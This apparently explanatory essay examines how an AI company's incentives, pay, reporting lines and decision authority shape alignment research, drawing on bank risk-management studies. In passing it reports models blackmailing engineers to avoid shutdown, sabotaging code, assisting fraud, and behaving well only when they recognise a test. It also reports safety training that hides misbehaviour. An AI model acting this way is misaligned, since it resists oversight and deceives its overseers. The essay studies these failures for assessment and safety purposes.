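# How to assess whether an AI company's structure supports or undermines alignment research

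## What would it mean for a company's structure to support alignment research?

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Much of it takes place inside frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability and compete with one another to build and sell them. These companies decide how many alignment researchers to hire, who manages them, and what happens when one of them finds a problem. Whether a company's structure supports or undermines this research matters to its employees, to auditors and regulators, and to anyone outside who has to judge the company's assurances.

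Definitions of alignment vary slightly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to high-level principles when its objectives conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. Research on either counts as alignment research.

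### One piece of alignment research

In 2025 Anthropic published a study that placed AI models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. Some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then looked for the cause. Anthropic considered three explanations: the training meant to make the model behave well might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing; the training meant to make it more capable might have had a bad side effect; or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on patterns it had learned earlier from human writing, including science fiction. The evidence pointed to a gap. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using software tools to act on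 its own, which the blackmail scenario involved.

The team tried the obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but the average rate of misconduct across three test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When they regenerated the answers so that the AI also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, lowered the rate about as much, even though these conversations were quite unlike the test scenarios.

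Anthropic has since changed the safety training of the models it releases. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that the company's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never blackmail in this test. It adds that Anthropic's auditing methods cannot yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

### Work that often goes under the same name

Companies usually use "safety teams" to mean all the teams whose main job is to study or reduce risks from the company's models. These teams include alignment researchers, but also people who do quite different work.

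Product safety covers the filters that block harmful requests and the training that makes a model refuse them. It mostly guards against misuse by users. Even if a filter blocks every question about bioweapons, we can't tell from that how the model will act when it runs unattended for a day.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes tests for dangerous capabilities as checks for particularly dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to aid in cyberattacks. Unlike the blackmail study, which measured what models did without being asked, these tests measure what a model can do.

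Another category is public policy work, such as commenting on bills, drafting standards and publishing papers on regulation. The Singapore Consensus does not include policy research in its account of technical safety.

Alignment research and product safety overlap. The same monitoring software can serve alignment research when researchers use it to catch a model pursuing something other than its instructions, or product safety when they use it to catch abusive customers. The distinction still matters when assessing a company, because a company can double its safety staff by hiring people to tune filters without adding anyone who works on alignment.

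### Why the work sits inside the companies

For their blackmail research, Kutasov and colleagues needed access to base models (models before safety training), to the company's own training process, and to colleagues who could alter the next product. Few outsiders have this access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Where developers grant more access, they usually do so by private contract, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

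Most universities can't afford to build a substitute, since developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The newest models are also the most worth studying, and companies run them internally before releasing them. Developing these models also leads to new ideas for alignment research. Pachocki points out that OpenAI's main method of watching for misalignment, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, became possible only through advances in reasoning models.

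The people best placed to find a flaw in a model work for the company that wants to sell it. This conflict of interest is only partial, since a company has commercial reasons to fix a model that blackmails its users. The interests conflict when a finding would delay a release, take computing power away from capabilities research (research aimed at making AI systems more capable), or give competitors and regulators information they could use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary and that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Both sides of the conflict appear in Pachocki's essay, which describes OpenAI's focus on AI that improves itself as the only way to remain at the frontier, but also warns that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to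 keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### Structure

A company's structure, for the purpose of this question, consists of four things:

- incentives: what the company and the people in it gain or lose by acting on alignment research, including revenue, pay and promotion;
- reporting lines: the chains of managers to whom teams answer, and who set their budgets, goals and pay;
- resources: money, staff, computing power, and access to models and data;
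- decision authority: the power to delay, change or stop the training, internal use or release of a model.

Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, so an assessor who tests one component in isolation can reach the wrong conclusion about the whole. This is a reason to examine a company's structure as well as its models. Their list of what auditors should see includes compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff, most of which can provide evidence about that structure.

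The definition leaves out a company's culture and the sincerity of its leaders, which many people would put first. Both matter; careless staff, for example, can follow the letter of every rule and still defeat its purpose. But outsiders cannot observe sincerity, and the company loses it when a sincere leader leaves. A board or a regulator can at least see who reports to whom and change that arrangement.

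### Support

A structure supports alignment research to the extent that a company passes four tests:

1. The research gets done.
2. It addresses the hard problems.
3. Its results are reported honestly.
4. Its results change what the company does.

Getting research done is the easiest of these, and AI is making it easier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A company with enough computing power can now produce a lot of alignment research with few people.

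It is less certain whether that research reaches the hard problems. Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge, meaning that a model has to apply the values it learned in training to situations its trainers never imagined. The blackmail work shows how a team can appear to solve this problem without solving it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues regard such training as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Teams are also drawn to problems whose results they can score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which AI agents worked on ten alignment failures, cautions that its results cover only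 tasks that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Nobody can yet measure directly whether a highly capable AI is aligned, so researchers study proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the proxies reveal. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that errors in this judgement could lead researchers to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no person or machine set out to deceive them. So besides not lying, a company that reports honestly states what its proxies leave out, as Anthropic did when it remarked on the limits of its auditing, and includes its bad results. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

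A company can do well on all of this and still fail to act on what its researchers find. Suppose it employs sixty alignment researchers, gives them ample computing power and lets them publish. Two weeks before a launch, they discover that the new model behaves well when it recognises a test and conceals its mistakes when it does not. They report this accurately, but they have no power to delay the launch, and their manager answers to the head of product, who has promised customers a date. The launch goes ahead unchanged. Four months later, the researchers publish their findings in a paper that other researchers admire. The company would rate highly on staff, chips and papers, even though the research had no effect on the launch.

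Going ahead would have been acceptable if the managers had judged the harm small, recorded why, and added monitoring to catch the concealed mistakes, because the finding would then have had an effect. The test is whether results *can* alter a decision, including an expensive one. The blackmail case counts only modestly in Anthropic's favour, because changing the mix of training data costs far less than holding back a product.

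### Three kinds of indicator

Outsiders cannot observe support directly, so they rely on indicators, which are observable facts that serve as evidence of it. Input indicators cover what goes into the research, such as budget and staff. Process indicators cover how the company handles the research, including who makes decisions about it, who may speak about it, and who must sign off on it. Outcome indicators cover the problems the research found and the decisions it changed.

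Inputs are the easiest to count, but they are becoming less informative. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the evaluator Apollo Research, report that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. With agents doing this much work, a count of safety researchers is a poor guide to how much research gets done. Counting the agents' activity instead rewards quantity over quality. Computing power may be the better measure of what a company puts in, but outsiders have trouble confirming it. When the independent evaluator METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, a planned check of the compute allocated to safety was dropped partway through.

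Process indicators come closer to answering the question, and public scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rely heavily on them. But they can record that someone approved a decision without showing whether that person exercised independent judgment. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that an AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. An organisation chart also doesn't distinguish a safety committee that reads what it is sent from one that approves everything.

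Outcomes are the most informative evidence because they come closest to the last and most demanding test. A company can hire staff and write a policy in a month, but a history of findings that changed expensive decisions is much harder to fake. Unfortunately, most of that history stays inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to establish how well current practices reduce risk, or even how consistently companies apply them.

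Even without secrecy, alignment research would be hard to assess. Capabilities research succeeds by showing that a system can do something, whereas alignment research, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), must provide evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent, including under conditions that no test covered. If a company finds few problems in a year, the research may have worked, or nobody may have looked hard enough. Finding many problems is also ambiguous. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four further failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Those failures reflect badly on the models but well on the search that found them, and a count of problems alone cannot separate the two.

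One way around this is to create outcomes on purpose. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how many they spot. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies do the same by planting flaws in the work of AI agents, or in the proposals that managers must approve, and counting how many get through. Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company has published a similar test of the human reviewers who check what those monitors flag. At Anthropic, these reviewers look at about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week.

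## Why might a company's incentives crowd out alignment research?

Incentives can crowd out alignment research even in a company where nobody opposes it. Staff have limited time and tend to spend it on work that their managers can see and reward. The value of six months spent finding out whether a new model hides its mistakes is much harder to see than the model's score on a coding test. Economists have studied the same problem in schools, factories and sales offices, and their standard model of it applies fairly well to AI companies.

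### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. A teacher who spends an hour on creative thinking gives up some bonus they could have earned by drilling, even though nothing in the scheme penalises creative thinking.

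A researcher who divides effort between capabilities (a) and alignment (s) faces a similar choice. Suppose the company pays b_a for each unit of capabilities effort and b_s for each unit of alignment effort, and that the effort costs the researcher ½(a² + s²) + k·a·s. The first part of the cost means that each task becomes more tiring the more of it the researcher does. In the second part, a positive k means that work on one task makes the other harder, as happens when both compete for the same working week. The researcher adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns, so b_a = a + k·s and b_s = s + k·a. Solving the two equations gives:

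s = (b_s − k·b_a) / (1 − k²)

With k = 0.5, the results are:

| Case | Reward for capabilities | Reward for alignment | Capabilities effort | Alignment effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Capabilities pays more | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Capabilities pays more still | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Company raises both rewards | 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Alignment is the only task | none | 0.6 | none | 0.60 |

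Raising the reward for capabilities work from 1.0 to 1.2 eliminates the alignment work, even though the reward for alignment stays the same. An assessor who asked only how the company rewards alignment researchers would miss the cause.

Companies often cannot measure alignment effort well enough to reward it. If a company can measure capabilities effort without error, and workers will do some alignment work without a bonus for it, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of capabilities effort reduces to b_a = B_a − k·B_s. B_a and B_s are what one more unit of capabilities effort and alignment effort are worth to the company, and k is how much alignment effort falls when capabilities effort rises by one unit. If B_a = 1 and k = 0.5, a company that values alignment effort as highly as capabilities effort should pay a bonus of 0.5, and one that values it twice as highly should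 pay no bonus. A fixed wage can therefore be better than performance pay even when the employer can measure one task perfectly.

But if alignment effort is worth only 0.2 to the company, the same formula gives a reward of 0.9. So a high reward for capabilities can have two explanations. The company may want more alignment research than it is getting and have designed its pay badly, in which case it would gain by fixing the mistake. Or alignment research may be worth less to the company than to everyone else, which better pay design won't change.

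Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. In the example, this brings alignment effort back to 0.6, though separating the teams also has drawbacks.

The worked example leaves out several things, most importantly that many alignment researchers care about the work for its own sake. We can model this by adding 0.3 to the reward for alignment. When the reward for capabilities is 1.2, the researcher then puts 0.4 into alignment instead of nothing. But each further increase of 0.1 in the capabilities reward still reduces alignment effort by about 0.07.

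The example also assumes that the two tasks get in each other's way, but sometimes they help each other. For instance, advances in reasoning models let OpenAI's researchers read a model's reasoning for signs of misalignment. If working close to the newest models makes alignment research easier, k is negative and the result reverses. At k = −0.5, raising the capabilities reward from 1.0 to 1.2 increases alignment effort from 1.47 to 1.60. And where AI agents do much of the research, computing power may be scarcer than human effort, so whoever allocates the chips, rather than the researcher, decides how to divide resources between the two tasks.

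The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from ordinary businesses. Electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no explicit bonus, while franchisees running near-identical restaurants paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest. A research laboratory may behave differently, but the logic isn't specific to restaurants.

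### Pay and promotion

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and legally had to disclose a good deal about how it pays people, so the amount of detail doesn't suggest that its incentives are worse than a rival's.

According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, holders of Anthropic stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* values all outstanding options and stock awards at the offer price of $83 a share and divides the total by the company's 5,300 employees, which gives nearly $44 million each. Few people will hold exactly that amount, because the average doesn't account for the cost of exercising options or how the shares are spread.

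The terms of the awards are more informative than the totals. Most of Anthropic's stock awards require four years of service and a performance condition, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* describes as the listing taking legal effect. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, received about $18 million in 2025, including some $13.3 million in equity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that his stock awards also depend on time and the listing. None of these conditions rewards a safety result or a product launch.

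Equity therefore works differently from b_a in the model. One researcher's choice of project can hardly move the share price at a company of 5,300 people, so equity should have little effect on how that researcher spends a week. It matters more for decisions that affect the whole company. If a long pause in development halved the share price, the average employee would lose about $22 million on paper. Both the executives who would order the pause and the staff who would have to go along with it stand to lose money.

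Staff who can sell their shares have less at stake and can better afford to resign over a disagreement. Anthropic has given its staff some chances to sell. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that in April 2026 the company completed a purchase of about $4.66 billion of shares from selected holders, including current and former employees. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company's 2026 results. Some employees have also pledged shares to charity. A pledge removes the personal gain, but the donor still has a reason to want a high share price, because it makes the gift larger.

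OpenAI tried to weaken the profit motive by capping what its investors and employees could earn, but in late 2024 it announced plans to overhaul that structure. Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that such caps work. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to new technology or to win business for their other products, and a cap on returns doesn't affect those motives. Weiss also argues that people with a limited upside become more cautious about money, and so less willing to give up value now for a gain later, a trade that strict safety standards require. The argument is theoretical, but it is a good reason to ask who holds the shares and what else they want before counting a profit cap as support for alignment research.

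Promotion fits the model better, because it depends on a person's own work. If a committee promotes people for shipping products, an alignment researcher who has spent a year showing that a safety method fails may have nothing to show the committee. An auditor or an employee with access to the records could compare how quickly alignment researchers and product engineers are promoted, read the written criteria, and check what happened to people whose findings delayed a launch. Outsiders have less evidence. Anthropic's filing does not disclose individual holdings, so they cannot use it to tell whether the company pays alignment researchers as well as their colleagues.

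Generous rewards for alignment researchers can still do harm if they are tied to the wrong measure. A company that promotes researchers for papers or benchmark scores encourages them to neglect work those measures miss, much as rewarding teachers for test scores encourages them to teach to the test. Paying a bonus for a low number of safety incidents is probably worse, since a team can earn it by looking less hard for incidents.

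### Deadlines, rivals and shareholders

The pressure to release models quickly comes from how AI companies make money. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that new models drive Anthropic's customer usage, and therefore its revenue. Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. It also told investors that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, and that safety competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds.

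Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what a delay could cost. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to a second Financial Express article, *Anthropic IPO*. If holding back new models for three months had stopped that growth, which is an extreme assumption, Anthropic would have taken in about $5.4 billion less. It could have survived that, since it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes. But by the end of September it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. A company with such commitments needs growth more than one without them, because it would owe much of that money even if customers bought less.

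A stock market listing adds to the pressure, though perhaps less than people expect. Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, so they influence the company mainly through the share price, which determines what staff equity is worth and how cheaply the company can raise money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* cites Google, which went public with the motto "Don't be evil" and within seven years faced federal charges of deceiving users about privacy, which it settled without admitting wrongdoing. The case shows that a stated purpose guarantees little, but one company's privacy record is weak evidence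 about alignment research at another.

Competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, a commitment that Gizmodo's *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development* calls half-hearted. Mowshowitz similarly reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the industry does. This condition is reasonable if a pause by one company would just give the lead to a less careful one. But it also means that Anthropic might continue development even after an alignment finding serious enough to justify stopping.

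### The commercial case for alignment research

There is also a good case that the pursuit of profit often helps alignment research. Customers who leave an AI agent to work unattended for a day need it to do what they meant. They will not keep paying for a coding agent that rigs its tests so that broken code appears to pass. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argues that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the same qualities are needed to avoid disaster. This overlap between what customers want and what safety requires should grow as agents take on longer and more valuable tasks.

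Safety failures also cost companies money. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop spending at any time, so one frightening incident could do a lot of damage. Anthropic warned investors that mishandling safety risks could hurt its brand and financial results, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports, and listed legal liability for harm among its risks. Safety work can also help with hiring, because researchers with several offers can choose the company whose caution they trust. A company that loses their trust may lose capabilities researchers as well. On this view, neglecting alignment is bad for business, and a company that does so will lose out to competitors.

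Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a reputation for safety is compatible with rapid growth. But safety may not have caused the growth, since customers may simply have liked the coding tools.

Companies have the strongest commercial reason to prevent failures that customers notice, that happen soon, and that customers can trace to the model. Much alignment research addresses such failures, including work on following instructions, admitting mistakes and monitoring agents. The commercial reason to prevent hidden failures is much weaker. Anthropic told investors that models' potential awareness of being evaluated significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, and its customers are in a worse position to judge. A quick fix that makes a model behave well in tests will sell as well as a real fix until something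 goes wrong. For example, Anthropic's early training against blackmail worked in the test and much less well elsewhere, but it would have satisfied most buyers.

Commercial motives also don't keep pace with the size of the harm, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, society should be willing to spend up to $10 billion a year to remove it. A company worth $2 trillion that the accident would ruin has reason to spend only $2 billion a year. For the most extreme risks, the financial signal disappears. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically.

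The profit motive also gives companies little reason to do research on models that do not exist yet, especially if rivals can read the results for free. It encourages them to fix a product so that they can sell it, but seldom to withhold it.

### "Accelerate now, pause later"

That last gap matters because some companies' long-term plans depend on being able to stop. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), by the LessWrong writer Raemon, describes the usual plan. A company uses weaker AI to work out how to align stronger AI, keeps each generation under close control, and pauses if the next one looks too dangerous. Most of the debate is about whether the first two steps are technically possible, but Raemon focuses on the pause. Raemon doubts that a company can accelerate now and stop later unless its employees already understand and accept a plan for stopping.

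The first difficulty is noticing when to pause capabilities research. The warning signs may be subtle, and people are bad at noticing things that would force them to abandon a major plan. Managers then have to find other work for everyone. Idle staff may carry on with capabilities research unsupervised, and staff who don't know what a pause would mean for them may fear for their jobs. Raemon has seen managers put off decisions they knew were right because the conversations felt awkward, and expects the same here, long before anyone announces a pause. If the company does pause, its capabilities researchers can take what they know to a competitor.

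Raemon concludes that a company needs to make this kind of organisational readiness one of its top three priorities, years ahead. The evidence is thin, consisting largely of personal experience, a conversation with a former biology lab worker, and a hospital group's report of far fewer serious safety events after eight years of effort, which Raemon is unsure whether to believe. But each step is plausible on its own, and the equity that Anthropic's staff now hold makes several of them harder.

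A company can prepare for a pause by giving each employee a second job to move to, promising to keep paying them, and buying back their shares in advance. Software companies reorganise often, and the people who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before. Anthropic's 2023 safety framework committed the company to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause. This kind of preparation addresses the fear of layoffs fairly well, but it helps less with the small group of capabilities researchers whose work would have to change and whom rivals most want to hire.

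Another reply is that a pause may be unnecessary. Michael Dickens, in *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, sides with Raemon. Companies put most of their human researchers on capabilities today, so Dickens expects them to do the same with AI researchers, using a competitor a few months behind as the excuse. A commenter answers that alignment's share of resources need not rise. If a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment both now and later, the later 5% will provide far more capable researchers, and alignment might keep pace. That depends on how quickly the alignment problem gets harder as models improve, which nobody knows.

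Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is, which is unknown. In *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* (2025), Raemon puts the chance that aligning superintelligent AI is really hard at 60% or more, and considers Anthropic's research culture badly suited to solving it. Anyone who shares that estimate will want a company that can stop development indefinitely. Someone more optimistic might settle for a company that can put half its researchers and computing power into safety for two years, which delays progress by roughly a year and is much easier to organise.

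An assessor can look for signs that a company intends to be able to pause development. One sign, suggested in *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, is that someone sits down with each new employee and explains that the company plans to pause at some point, and that their equity might then lose most of its value. This is easy to say, so it would be weak evidence alone. It would count for more if the company had also offered its capabilities researchers cash in place of some of their shares, and could show what work those researchers would do during the pause.

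## Have independence and reporting lines mattered in other industries?

The best statistical evidence on whether an internal safety function changes results comes from banks. Banks have employed risk officers for decades, their share prices give a daily measure of trouble, and they all went through the same severe crisis in 2007 and 2008. Studies of that period suggest that risk officers help when they have rank, pay and access to the board, and that simply appointing them does little. Spaceflight, nuclear power and corporate research offer less evidence, but they cover questions the bank studies leave out, including who pays for the checking and for the research.

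### Scoring a bank's risk function

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether American banks with stronger risk management took smaller losses. They could not observe strength directly, so they built an index from facts that banks disclose. Four of its six items concern the chief risk officer, who is in charge of risk across the whole bank, and the other two concern the board's risk committee. The last column of the table suggests how an assessor might adapt each item to an AI company.

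| Item | Scoring | Average across banks and years | Possible counterpart at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk officer exists | 1 if yes, 0 if no | 80.6% | One person answers for the safety of all models |
| Officer is an executive | 1 if yes, 0 if no | 40.2% | That person belongs to the executive team |
| Officer is among the five best-paid executives | 1 if yes, 0 if no | 20.5% | The same |
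| Officer's pay relative to the chief executive's | Ratio, leaving out the officer's shares and options | 31.3% | The same ratio, with equity included |
| Committee experience | 1 if an independent member has worked in finance | 30.7% | An independent member has worked on AI safety |
| Committee activity | 1 if it met more often than the average bank's | 43.9% | It meets more often than rivals' committees |

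Ellul and Yerramilli combined the items using principal component analysis, which chooses weights so that a single score captures as much of the variation among banks as possible. A bank's index is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆z₆, where each z is how far the bank is above or below that year's average on one item, and each w is that item's weight. Items that tend to rise and fall together get larger weights.

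With this method, the researcher doesn't have to decide whether pay matters more than meetings. But the weights show only which features go together, and a feature can have a large weight without reducing risk. An item also stops being useful for comparing banks once they all satisfy it, as they did by 2008 for having a risk officer.

Scoring AI companies this way would raise some practical problems. There are too few frontier AI companies to estimate a weight for each of the six items, so simply counting them would probably work as well. Pay is also hard for outsiders to find out. Banks had to disclose it only for their five best-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that any other risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth. Any measure of pay would also have to include equity at a company like Anthropic, where it made up most of the chief executive's pay in 2025.

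### What the index predicted

The sample covered 72 listed banking groups, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It was 4.7% for the average bank. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical model. For the average bank, that would be a useful but modest reduction, from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

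Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the crisis, with fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. High-scoring banks seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that link lost statistical significance once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very largest banks holding a disproportionate share.

A cautious bank may choose both low risks and a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer's power does not explain the low risks. There is some evidence for this. Banks that suffered the largest losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it any more than other banks did, as they would have if they were simply learning from their mistakes.

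Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the two explanations. They compared each bank with itself over time to remove the influence of any permanent culture, and this produced the larger estimate of 13.2%. The link with tail risk also remained when they used only the part of a bank's score that they could predict from reforms at other banks of similar size, assuming those reforms don't directly change the bank's own losses. They conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the entire result, though they believe such changes matter too.

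Ellul and Yerramilli's evidence supports a strong risk function as a whole, but it does not show which component an assessor should watch. When they replaced the index with two of its components, the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee, neither predicted changes in tail risk within the same bank.

It also suggests that investors are unlikely to demand one. Banks with higher scores earned better share returns during the crisis, but not in ordinary years. If AI is similar, a company's shareholders may see the benefit of a strong safety function only after a crisis in which they needed it.

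### Who the risk officer answers to

The index leaves out reporting lines, but Aebi, Sabato and Schmid examined them in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). They had the necessary data for 85 American banks, whose shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, share returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board than at the rest, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Profits showed the same pattern.

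These huge differences come from very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had an officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. Two or three banks with unusual luck could account for much of the gap. Aebi and colleagues also had no good way to rule out that some other feature of those banks explained both the reporting line and the result. The direction of the effect is plausible, since a chief executive who wants growth has reason to discount a subordinate's warnings, but we can have little confidence in its size.

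Their results on committees suggest that checking whether a committee exists is not enough. Having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, but returns were better when the committee met more often. On their main estimates, a bank with a committee did worse than a similar bank without one unless the committee met at least seven times a year. The average was about four. Only about 20 of the banks had a risk committee, so seven meetings is not a reliable target, but an assessor can reasonably ask an AI company how often its safety committee meets.

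Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons they did worse. The same was true of banks with more directors from finance, although Ellul and Yerramilli count such experience as a strength. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders welcomed at the time. Reporting directly to the board is therefore more useful when the directors have reasons to care about something besides the share price.

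### Appointments required by law

After the crisis, American law created something close to an experiment. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had both. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared them with the banks that had to change:

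effect = (change in risk at banks forced to comply) − (change in risk at banks that already complied)

The subtraction removes the effects of the crisis ending and of other parts of the law, as long as these affected both groups equally. Because the law forced the change, this design handles reverse causation better than the earlier studies. The sample was 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. As a second check, the economists compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

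They found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk. In a later version, they extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 variations of the analysis. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the other 83%, according to their summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023).

Ellul and Yerramilli's index measured how much rank and pay a risk officer had, whereas the Dodd-Frank study measured whether the bank had one. The Dodd-Frank result therefore doesn't prove that Ellul and Yerramilli merely found cautious banks behaving cautiously, though that may be partly right. The law said the officer should report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether this happened. They suggest that other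 aspects of risk management may matter more than the existence of the post. A bank that creates a post only because it has to can easily leave its holder without influence, and an AI company could do the same with a head of safety.

Appointing a risk officer might even do harm. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examines how banks came to hold so many complex derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. The study covered the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked at the time. Banks with a chief risk officer used substantially more of the riskiest derivatives, but not more of the safer, traditional ones.

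The study offers two explanations for why banks expanded in derivatives after appointing senior risk officers. Risk managers had lost influence during the 1990s boom and regained it by presenting themselves as able to increase profits for a given level of risk, so they already favoured derivatives when they reached senior posts. Their appointment may also have led other managers to relax because they assumed someone else was now handling risk. The study is observational, and banks already planning to expand in derivatives may have hired risk officers for that reason. Still, both explanations could apply to AI companies. A head of safety who gains influence by helping products launch on time may become reluctant to delay one, and engineers who know the company has a large alignment team may look less carefully for problems themselves.

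### Who pays the safety staff

The bank studies barely cover budgets, which were central to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February that year, killing its seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers who feared damage asked for images of the wing, but shuttle managers did not obtain them. The Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

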